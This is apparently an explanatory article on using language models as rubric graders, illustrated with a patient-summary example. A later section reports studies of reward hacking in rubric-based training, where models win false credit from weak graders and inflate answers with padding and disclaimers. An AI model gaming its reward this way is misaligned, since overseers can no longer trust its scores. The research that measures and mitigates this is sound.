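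A teacher who wants examples to convey a policy on unlisted facts has to include such facts in them. One example could show a summary that earned a point for mentioning the relief at rest, and explain that this fact supports the diagnosis. Another could show a summary that mentioned the blue shirt and earned nothing for it. Without the second example, the grader might learn to reward any additional sentence. Nobody has compared prompts with and without such a pair of examples.

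### Reasoning before the score

In the experiment by Stadler and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples barely changed the models' agreement with the experts, but it made their scores more repeatable. Agreement among GPT-4o's five runs, corrected for chance, rose from 0.59 to 0.94, and among Mistral Large's from 0.66 to 0.91.

This was a weak test of reasoning, because the models returned only scores. Habibullah and colleagues tested it more directly by switching on the internal reasoning of Gemini Flash-Lite. Its average error on the computer vision exam fell from 3.3 points to 2.1, and its offset from −1.8 to about −0.2. Reasoning also removed most of the error that the strict preamble had added, bringing the average down from 5.8 points to 3.7.

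Reasoning did not improve the stronger Gemini 3 Flash's grading on a sample of 100 students. Its error was 1.2 points without reasoning and 1.4 with it. Mao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro made large errors more often when it had to verify mathematics solutions before scoring them. Reasoning seems to help most when a grader would otherwise misjudge the answer, and less when the disagreement is over how many points to deduct for a mistake.

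A grader can also list the criteria it marks as met before giving the total. Poličar and colleagues found in informal tests that this made the verdicts more accurate, and that the models almost never added up the points wrongly. They still advise teachers to test the wording of each criterion first, because models can be "unpredictably pedantic".

In the study by Croxford and colleagues, scores from o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' scores and a median difference of zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary, while the physicians took about ten minutes. This shows that a reasoning model can apply broad attributes such as thoroughness much as clinicians do, though not that the reasoning was responsible, since o3-mini also differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

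If the instruction is closed, reasoning about the relief at rest won't change the score. The grader may write that the student made a useful observation and then correctly give no point for it. With an open instruction, the teacher can read the grader's written reasons and check the fact that earned the bonus.

### One request or several

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways to set up a grader. The simplest puts the whole rubric in one request. The second sends each listed item in a separate request and adds up the yes-or-no verdicts. The third has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, the fourth splits a descriptive rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and the fifth uses the software DSPy to search for a better prompt.

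The table compares grading all rubric items in one request with grading each item in a separate request, on two tasks. The first is a set of 48 written biology questions with up to 22 criteria each, and the second is a set of logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence. The figures are average errors relative to the scores of biologists with doctorates, as a percentage of the scale.

| Grader | Biology, one request | Biology, one per item | DNA order, one request | DNA order, one per item |
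|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

On the biology questions, separate requests helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. But separate requests increased every model's error on the DNA task, so size can't be the whole explanation. Most of the differences on the biology questions are within the margin of error, and all five models are old.

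The more elaborate methods sometimes made grading much less accurate. When a model rewrote the rubric for a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 10% to 44%. DSPy raised GPT-4o's error on school essays from 12% to 33%, perhaps because it had tuned the prompt on artificial answers that didn't resemble real ones.

Dev and colleagues recommend sending the whole rubric in one request by default. This is sensible for cost and simplicity, but their headline result makes the case for it look stronger than it is. The 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error is relative to weaker grading models that used the same kind of prompt, not to the other four methods, so it mostly shows that better models grade better.

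Splitting the rubric into separate requests doesn't fix a bad instruction either. Habibullah and colleagues kept the strict preamble and sent each rubric row separately to four models whose grading the preamble had made unusable. Only GLM-4 32B became usable again, with its error falling from 8.9 points to 5.0. Llama 3.1 8B still gave every student zero. Combining a strict and a neutral grade in a third call returned all four models to roughly their accuracy with the neutral prompt alone, but took three calls instead of one. Further training on about 3,900 human-marked answers worked better. After this training, harsh preambles changed the average error by at most 0.32 points in a test with five small models.

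If each request covers only one listed criterion, no request covers the relief at rest. A teacher could add a final request: "List any correct, relevant facts in the summary that no criterion covers, and quote the record for each." The teacher could then decide what these facts are worth without changing the verdicts on the listed criteria. False credit would also be easier to find, because each bonus would come with a quotation to check. No study in this section has tried this.

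The last request could instead ask for an overall rating of the summary's content, though the choice of scale may then matter. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the models' average ratings agreed best with the graduate students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. But the best scale varied between benchmarks, and only 25 of the items were news summaries. The models were also less consistent across scales when rating summaries than when rating more objective tasks, so a teacher shouldn't compare overall ratings from different scales simply by converting the numbers.

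## Revising the rubric itself

A prompt can tell a grader how to treat unlisted facts in general, but the teacher still has to decide whether the relief at rest deserves a point. The rubric is the place to record that decision. Most of the evidence on revising rubrics concerns strictness in general, but one experiment on computer security reports comes close to directly testing an unlisted fact.

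### One round of revision

The teacher has an expert and the model score the same sample of summaries, then looks at every disagreement. The model may have misread a criterion, the rubric may lack something the expert values, or the expert may have made a mistake. The teacher edits the rubric and tests the new version on summaries that were not used to revise it.

Different causes need different remedies. Han and Kim (2026) describe a clear misreading in *Agreement Without Alignment*. One medical criterion required that an answer ask the user no follow-up questions, and they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a test answer containing only such questions. The model correctly explained that the answer failed, then returned the verdict "met". Adding facts to this rubric would not help. Rewording the criterion without the negative might, although Han and Kim didn't try it.

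Fresh summaries matter because an edit can fit the old ones too closely. Suppose one student wrote "his shirt was soaked through" and the teacher adds this phrase to the sweating criterion. That student's score will almost certainly improve, but this doesn't show how the grader will score another student who writes "drenched". With 40 summaries, the teacher could revise the rubric using 20 and test it on the other 20. If the test leads to another edit, the next test needs new summaries.

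### Widening a narrow criterion

Mr Miller's fifth criterion is "Mentions that he is sweating." Suppose the disagreements show that the cardiologist gives full marks to students who leave out the sweating but mention the relief at rest. Asked why, the cardiologist explains that the fifth point is for a further sign that the heart is the cause, and that either fact will do. The teacher then rewrites the criterion:

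"Reports at least one feature of this episode, besides the pressure behind the breastbone and its spread to the left arm, that supports a cardiac cause. The feature must be in the record. Examples are sweating and relief at rest."

The table shows how a grader should apply the two versions if the record mentions that the pain began on the stairs but does not mention a spray.

| The student writes | Old criterion | New criterion |
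|---|---|---|
| "He is diaphoretic." | Met | Met |
| "The pain eases when he rests." | Unmet | Met |
| "The pain began on the stairs." | Unmet | Met |
| "The pain eased after a nitroglycerin spray." | Unmet | Unmet |
| "He is wearing a blue shirt." | Unmet | Unmet |

The sentence about the stairs is the most useful test, because neither version mentions stairs. If the grader rejects it, the grader is probably treating the two examples as a complete list.

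Under the new criterion, a student who reports both the sweating and the relief gets one point, the same as a student who reports only one of them. If every doctor would want to know about the sweating, the two facts aren't interchangeable, and the teacher should keep the old criterion and add a second one for the relief. A student who included all five original facts and nothing else would then drop from 5/5 to 5/6. The grader also has more to judge under the wider criterion, so its verdicts may become less consistent.

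### Three rounds with GPT-4o

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, Olvet, Kruidering and colleagues (2026) had the May 2024 version of GPT-4o score student answers to four exam questions from two American medical schools, in three rounds. Each question had roughly 100 to 160 answers, all marked by one faculty member. Between rounds, at least two faculty members reviewed the answers where GPT-4o and the original marker disagreed, decided on the correct score and edited the rubric. The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the faculty.

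| Question | Type of rubric | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited tumour syndrome | Points for listed components | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| How two bacteria survive in cells | Points for listed components | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Drug poisoning | Holistic | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Drug dose | Holistic | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

These gains probably overstate what the edits achieved. Every round used the same student answers, so the faculty tested each revised rubric on the answers that had shaped it. When the reviewers decided that the original marker had been wrong, they also corrected the reference score before the next round, which could raise agreement without any change to the rubric. They reviewed only disagreements, so any mistake that GPT-4o and the marker shared stayed in the reference scores. Scoring new answers with both the first and the last rubric, and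 comparing the results with marks from faculty who had not seen GPT-4o's scores, would separate these effects.

The faculty's changes to the rubric are more informative than the kappas. On the bacteria question, GPT-4o had rejected accurate terms that weren't in the rubric. Adding alternative phrases reduced these false rejections, but the errors returned when the faculty cut the phrases back in round three. On the drug poisoning question, the faculty deleted the words "prolonged" and "all" from the description of one score because GPT-4o was taking them too literally.

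Adding a model answer could make the grader stricter. The model answer for the bacteria question mentioned that a bacterium uses a protein called actin to move between cells. The rubric gave no points for this fact, but GPT-4o took a point off students who left it out, and stopped once the faculty removed the sentence. On the drug poisoning question, kappa fell after they added a model answer. Model answers don't always do harm, since the grader did well on the drug dose question with three of them. Still, a teacher who adds a sample summary mentioning the relief at rest should check that the grader doesn't start to require it.

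Olvet and colleagues also saw faculty and GPT-4o treat extra content differently. On the tumour question, faculty sometimes gave credit for true statements that did not answer the question, which the reviewers counted as a marking error. On the dose question, GPT-4o occasionally took a point off for extraneous information. Neither case involves a relevant unlisted fact, but both are reasons for the rubric to specify how graders should treat extra content.

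### Letting the graders' disagreements guide the edits

Expert marks are expensive, so Han and Kim tried to do without them. They reasoned that a clause is probably ambiguous and needs clearer wording if several models disagree about it. Their five graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

A separate run of Opus 5.5 split each rubric into small clauses. The graders applied these to a development sample, and Opus rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most, up to half of each rubric and at most five clauses. As a control, Opus also rewrote an equal number of other clauses. Han and Kim then compared the versions on new items from three datasets with human ratings, which they used only for evaluation. The experiment took 129,770 grading requests.

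Agreement among the graders clearly rose on only one dataset, SummEval, a set of news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several graders and corrects for chance, rose by 0.069 on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the control clauses barely changed alpha there, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. Alpha rose by 0.027 on a set of chatbot conversations, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as a meaningful effect. It did not detectably change on HealthBench.

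Agreement with people did not detectably change on any of the three. On the news summaries, the correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), which is consistent with a small gain or loss but rules out a large improvement. The HealthBench result is less informative because the five edited criteria covered only 15% of the test items.

Han and Kim suggest that the editor resolved each ambiguity without knowing which reading the human raters intended. If "cardiovascular risk factors" could mean one factor or all of them, the editor can choose "all" and the five graders will then agree with each other, even if the cardiologist accepts one. They recommend using the graders' disagreements to find unclear clauses and human marks to decide what they should mean.

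The method has a more basic limitation with unlisted facts. Graders can disagree only about clauses that are in the rubric, so if no clause mentions the relief at rest, the procedure has no clause to repair.

### How much the rubric's content matters

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of changing the rubric with that of changing the grader. They invented 12 companies' cloud computing systems, each with two main security weaknesses, and wrote correct and flawed reports on them. The grader saw an inventory of the system, a report and a list of yes-or-no checks. A report passed only if it met every check.

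Changing the rubric affected pass rates for correct reports far more than changing the model. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 passed 96% to 100% of these reports when using six checks written by hand, but 0% to 4% when using twelve checks written by Opus. Many of Opus's checks required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix a weakness.

However, this compares a good rubric with a very bad one, and all three graders come from one company. Goel and colleagues tested graders from three companies, and these differed much more when they applied the same criteria to research plans. The pass rule also magnified the effect of bad checks. With another rubric by Opus, allowing one unmet check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%. By contrast, a student who fails an unreasonable criterion on Mr Miller's rubric loses one point and can still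 earn the other four.

A test with human labels supports the same conclusion. Sonnet 5.5 graded answers and news summaries that people had already checked for made-up content. It passed 81% of the faithful ones without a checklist and 41% with ten general checks. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed a check that ruled out conclusions the source didn't directly support. They failed because answering from several passages usually takes some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

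In the same study, Asgari and colleagues tested almost directly how grading treats an unlisted fact. After writing the checks, they added one more real weakness to each inventory. In the published example, two reports are identical except that one has an extra sentence about old access keys that nobody has replaced. Both pass the hand-written checks, so the extra sentence earns no credit. Across all 12 systems, the hand-written checks never failed a report for omitting the new weakness.

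They then let Opus revise its rubric once, using 36 reports from four of the systems, each labelled "pass" or "fail". The share of correct reports that passed rose from 6% to about 83%. Opus also added an open check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. With this rubric, Sonnet failed all 12 reports that omitted the new weakness, including those on the eight systems with no labelled examples. Sonnet still failed 6 of 36 correct reports, but none because of the new checks.

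A grader can therefore use a rubric to account for a fact its author did not foresee, if one criterion is open and the grader has a source to check. But the labels came from how the researchers built the test, not from expert ratings. The open criterion also requires completeness, which is reasonable for a short inventory of weaknesses but not for a patient summary with limited space. A teacher would need to give optional credit for completeness instead of requiring it, which the experiment did not test.

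### When a model reviews the rubric

Asking a model to look for ambiguities and gaps in a rubric is much cheaper than collecting expert marks. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models do this for four rounds without labelled reports. They started once from the hand-written rubric and once from the rubric Opus had revised using labels. Sonnet graded the results.

| Reviewer | Correct reports passed, from the hand-written rubric | Unforeseen omissions caught, from the label-based rubric |
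|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, allowed only to delete or merge checks | 100% | 100% |

The reviewers made the hand-written rubric too strict, mainly by requiring advice on fixes. They made the label-based rubric worse by closing its open check. Opus removed this check from nearly every system's rubric, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. Sonnet replaced it with a list of the items it expected. Haiku kept it but, for several systems, added that the inventory contained no further weakness. A teacher who asks a model to tidy up Mr Miller's new criterion could easily get back a fixed list of two symptoms.

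The human-labelled answers and summaries showed similar drift. Revising the rubric with labels had raised the pass rate for faithful texts from 43% to 71%, but a single review by Opus lowered it to 46%.

Tests written by Opus didn't reveal the problem. In another attempt to repair its strict rubric, Opus wrote sample reports with the verdicts they should get, and the grader agreed with at least 71 of 72 verdicts each time. The rubric still passed only 6% of the real correct reports, because Opus had written its "good" samples to its own standard. A test set with too few correct reports can hide the same fault. The strict rubric caught 99% of flawed reports, so it would be 89% accurate on a set in which nine out of ten reports were flawed.

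Asgari and colleagues decide which checks to protect using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Under their pass rule, the checks that reject a report share responsibility for the rejection equally. Suppose check A alone rejects one bad report, A and B both reject another, and B alone rejects a good one. A is credited with 1.5 correct rejections, while B is credited with half a correct rejection and one false rejection. Deleting B would let the good report pass, and A would still reject both bad ones.

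By this measure, the reviewers often deleted the wrong checks. Of 186 deleted checks, 78 had each been the only check to catch at least one flawed report, and only 2 had helped to reject a correct one. Asgari and colleagues then blocked changes to checks that came from people or labels, and used the Shapley figures to screen the other edits. This kept 9 of 10 revision runs within 5 percentage points of their starting quality. On a rubric like Mr Miller's, where the points add up, the teacher can just count false rejections and false credits for each criterion.

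### Finding gaps and narrow criteria

A teacher can also check a rubric for likely faults before grading any students with it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* developed from an April 2026 list of rubric faults. That list had one category, "misaligned or rigid", for criteria that grade the wrong thing or demand something narrower than the task does. For example, a rubric for a program that reads data files is rigid if it requires a specific software library when another works equally well, unless the task named that library. The current version mostly treats "misaligned" and "rigid" as separate faults.

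The guide's "missing criteria" category applies when the task requires something that no criterion checks. The relief at rest arguably fits this category if the teacher asked for a summary of the findings that matter for diagnosis, but if the teacher asked only for a short summary, leaving it out of the criteria isn't clearly a fault.

Models are not yet reliable at naming these faults. The researchers planted eight kinds of fault in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the fault or answer "none". It was right 57% of the time, and it answered "none" for only 18% of the intact rubrics. A simple statistical classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric was right 75% of the time, but it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which a teacher would not have.

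One of those measurements, Lawshe's content validity ratio, is easy to calculate by hand. Each panel member judges whether a criterion is essential, and the ratio is the number of "essential" votes minus half the panel size, divided by half the panel size. If four of five cardiologists consider the sweating essential, it scores (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. If three consider the relief at rest essential, it scores 0.2. GPT-5.5 simulated the guide's panels, but a teacher could ask real colleagues about facts that are not yet in the rubric.

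*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics, has a more specific test for narrow criteria. It instructs the model to drop a criterion, or give it less weight, if a response could fail it while still answering the central question correctly by a valid alternative route. This works well when a question has one answer and several methods. The test is harder to apply to patient summaries, because a good summary can leave out almost any single fact, so nearly every item on a checklist would fail the test. For summaries, the test is better used as a prompt to consider alternatives than as a reason to delete criteria.

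The system also searches for gaps in the rubric. One model call writes a response that satisfies every criterion, and another, which is not given the rubric, lists what a careful expert would still find missing from that response. A third turns the valid omissions into new criteria. For Mr Miller's rubric, the first call might produce a summary with all five facts, and the second might list what relieves the pain as missing.

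Tkachenko and colleagues tested the whole process with GPT-5.1 as the rubric writer and GPT-5 mini as the grader. They measured how similarly the generated rubrics and expert rubrics ranked the same responses. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation rose from 0.364 for the selected first draft to 0.395 after all the additions, and to 0.408 after the system removed misleading criteria. A second round raised it to 0.428. The gain is modest. The researchers did not separately test the question about alternative routes, and they recommend that experts review the results.

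A usable rubric has to be short, so candidate criteria must be selected as well as generated. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6 Sol generate criteria for four legal review tasks. The full pool covered 88% of the criteria in the experts' rubrics, but the 60 top-ranked candidates covered only 35%. Ranking the candidates using the experts' rubrics could achieve the full 88% with 60 candidates, so the drop came from the ranking rather than the 60-candidate limit.

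A formula, not GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the candidates, and it favoured those whose wording resembled that of many others. The result therefore shows that repetition is a poor guide to importance, not that models choose criteria badly. A formula like this would probably favour five versions of "mentions chest pain" over a single mention of the relief at rest. GPT-5.6 Sol itself judged which criteria matched the experts', with no human check, and there were only four tasks.

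Human preferences can also guide the choice of criteria. *PReMISE* keeps a criterion if the answer people preferred usually scores higher on it. With criteria chosen this way, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.5 correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred in 68.6% of cases on average, up from 65.0%, though Qwen3-32B did better with no rubric. These were general criteria for many kinds of question, not lists of facts.

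A second repair in that study rewrites criteria to make them harder to exploit, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward. Successful exploits fell from 46.4% to 36.0% of attempts. The procedure accepts an edit if exploits fall and the graders still agree well enough, but it doesn't require false rejections to stay low. A teacher who adds such a clause to stop graders from giving credit for the blue shirt should therefore also check that students still get their point for the relief at rest.

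## What happens when rubric scores train a model

When rubric scores are used as training rewards, a gap in the rubric affects every summary the model writes from then on. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based only on the literal request rewards beginner vocabulary lists, and training on it teaches the model to follow the wording of a request over its context.

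Most of the evidence below concerns rubric rewards in general. One experiment, on video captions, gave credit for correct unlisted facts during training. None of the experiments tracked such facts in summaries or compared the results with expert ratings.

### The weighted reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early work on this kind of training, sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus "pitfalls" for common mistakes. A common form of the reward extends the fixed-list score with negative weights for undesirable properties. With *wᵢ* as the weight and *mᵢ* as the grader's verdict, as before, it is

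*R* = (sum of *wᵢmᵢ* over positive criteria + sum of |*wᵢ*|(1 − *mᵢ*) over negative criteria) / (sum of all |*wᵢ*|)

An answer therefore earns points for including the right content and avoiding unwanted content. Suppose Mr Miller's age and sex are together worth 1 point, the pressure behind his breastbone is worth 3, and his risk factors, the spread to his left arm, and the sweating are worth 2 each. A sixth criterion, "reports a finding that is not in the record", has a weight of −2, so the absolute values of the weights add up to 12.

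Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

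| Summary | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All five listed facts | 12/12 = 1.00 | +1 |
| All five listed facts and the relief at rest | 12/12 = 1.00 | +1 |
| The relief at rest, but no sweating | 10/12 = 0.83 | −1 |
| All five listed facts and an invented nitroglycerin spray | 10/12 = 0.83 | −1 |

Training pushes the model away from the third summary as strongly as from the fourth, although everything in the third is true. The first two summaries get the same push as each other, so training doesn't teach the model to mention the relief.

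Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive a limit on how much criteria missing from the rubric can distort one training step. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria. The step computed from the rubric then differs from the ideal step by at most *G* times the total weight of the unlisted criteria, where *G* reflects how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. This limit describes the worst case, and the rubric can still push the model in a useful direction if answers with the listed facts also tend to contain the unlisted ones.

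### Training against a weak grader

A model can raise its reward without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separate two causes. The grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions with rubrics written by language models. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers to 300 test questions in each field. At each check, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria since the previous check that all three panel models rejected.

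With the weak grader, the false share of new credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. These figures cover only new credit, so they don't mean that 65% of the model's total score was false. The rise may partly reflect that the model makes its easiest real improvements first. However, the panel's scores stopped improving while the weak grader's kept rising. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in false credit under the weak grader.

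Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted all 53,447 false credits from the four main runs into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as "pressure behind his breastbone" when the criterion also requires a sudden onset.
- In 34.6%, the grader supplied something the answer never stated, as with "textbook cardiac chest pain", or accepted a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires.
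- In 29.4%, the grader matched the answer too loosely, for example by accepting nausea as sweating because both can accompany a heart attack.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in similar proportions. Models sorted the errors into types, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

Goel and colleagues' graders made the opposite error and rejected research plans that experts accepted. Their prompt demanded strictness, but training may also favour generous errors, because the model learns to produce more answers like those that get false credit and fewer like those that the grader wrongly rejects.

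In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3 models of three sizes, again with GPT-4o mini as the training grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the largest model's answers on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o mini gave rose to 72%. Almost all of GPT-4o mini's errors were giving credit for criteria the answers didn't meet.

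Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick works every time. For the largest model, this raised the average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. In medicine, the highest score during training was almost the same with and without these omissions (31.5% and 31.2%), so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked about as well. Developers would need a better grader, or a substitute for one, to find that peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose having the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measuring how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and measuring it requires no outside grader.

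### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

The second cause remains even when the grader applies the rubric well. Mahmoud and colleagues had three models compare the original model with the medical model trained under the strong grader. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the figures are about 86% and 82%.

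The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this. Presence criteria, which ask for an answer to contain something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which ask it to avoid errors or other undesirable content, carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer. The average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

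This link between the rubrics and the decline in quality is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on more balanced rubrics. They found a milder form of the same pattern on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and suggest that this fits its larger share of absence criteria (22.5%). But HealthBench's rubrics were not used for the training or for these ratings, so they can't explain the smaller fall.

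The references are also models. The panel matched human experts reasonably well on individual criteria, but no humans compared the original and trained models' answers overall. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

The results also depend heavily on the judges' instructions. These judges had no rubric, but their instructions listed the qualities in the table, including conciseness, and asked for special attention to false claims. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used both these instructions and a second set, from Rezaei and colleagues, which mentions depth and level of detail. One of the paper's trained models beat the original on 21% of medical prompts under the first set and 89% under the second. The paper does not include the second comparison for ordinary rubric training. The 78.4%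 is therefore good evidence that the trained model's answers were longer and less accurate, but weaker evidence that most readers would prefer the original model's answers.

### Penalties and new criteria

If rubrics reward additions too much, the obvious remedy is to penalise errors and padding. Ryu and colleagues tested several ways to do this on the same small Qwen model and medical data, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader during training. GPT-5.4 then judged the results under the instructions that stress conciseness and accuracy.

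| Reward | Listed criteria met | Sentences both necessary and correct | Preferred to original model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
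| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Trained with only the rubric as its reward, the model answered a question about coughs, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then repeated much of its answer several times. The damage was milder in science, where judges preferred the trained model on 38.6% of prompts.

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer is too coarse. An answer with nine errors and one with three both fail, so removing six errors doesn't raise the score. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns answers about images, uses a harsher penalty that cancels the credit from all the positive criteria when a pitfall is confirmed. Errors then lower the score more, but a grader's mistake about a pitfall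 also distorts it more.

FORK, the reward that Ryu and colleagues propose, assigns one unit of credit to each criterion the answer meets and divides it equally among the sentences that support that criterion. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader chooses. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the weighted share of criteria met. Repetition lowers the reward because repeated sentences split the same credit.

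Rezaei and colleagues add missing criteria to the rubric during training. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide rewards only the mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds "This reaction is specific to CO2" gets no credit for this useful point. At each training step, the researchers use OpenAI's o3-mini to compare eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. They use it to look for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turn them into new weighted criteria. GPT-4.1 mini then grades the answers on the old and new criteria together.

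With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general chatbot test, to 55.0%, from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics. But much of the gain may come from longer answers. On the length-adjusted version of the test, the original model scored 28.2%, fixed rubrics 28.0%, and the new method 30.4%. A variant that always compared the current model with the original one scored 54.0% without the length adjustment and 31.5% with it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions where extra detail shouldn't matter, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1% with the new method and to 37.6% with the variant.

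The poor result in Ryu and colleagues' table may have several causes. Their starting rubrics came from models and averaged more than twice as many criteria as the general human-written ones, and their judges gave more weight to conciseness. New criteria can also encourage longer answers. In Rezaei and colleagues' example about a chemical synthesis, the new criteria called for reaction monitoring, purification, economic analysis and advice on scaling up, and only one of 13 called for a concise answer. *EvoRubric* (2026), a later method, checks that new criteria are valid before using them in scoring and penalizes overlong output.

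This method could make the relief at rest a listed fact, but only if one of the compared summaries mentions it. Because o3-mini is prompted not to add criteria from its own knowledge, a fact that the model never writes can't enter the rubric.

### Would credit for unlisted facts help?

Rewarding a model for every correct fact risks making its answers less relevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for accuracy alone produced answers that judges preferred to the original model's 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail increased both accuracy and the number of correct facts, but the preference rate fell to 36.9% because the model added true statements that were less relevant to the question. A combined reward for accuracy and relevance raised the rate to 54.4%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a trade-off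 between the number of claims and their accuracy.

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward, CuRe, splits a caption into single claims, checks them against the video and matches them to claims in a reference caption. A supported claim gets full credit if it matches the reference and half credit if it doesn't. The coverage part of the reward caps the number of unmatched claims that can earn credit at the number of reference claims the caption missed. Without this cap, the model could raise its score by adding correct but redundant details.

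In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a third design to train a model to find weaknesses in research papers. A point counts towards precision if a grader considers it sound and substantive, whether or not it appears in the reference reviews. Only reference points count towards recall.

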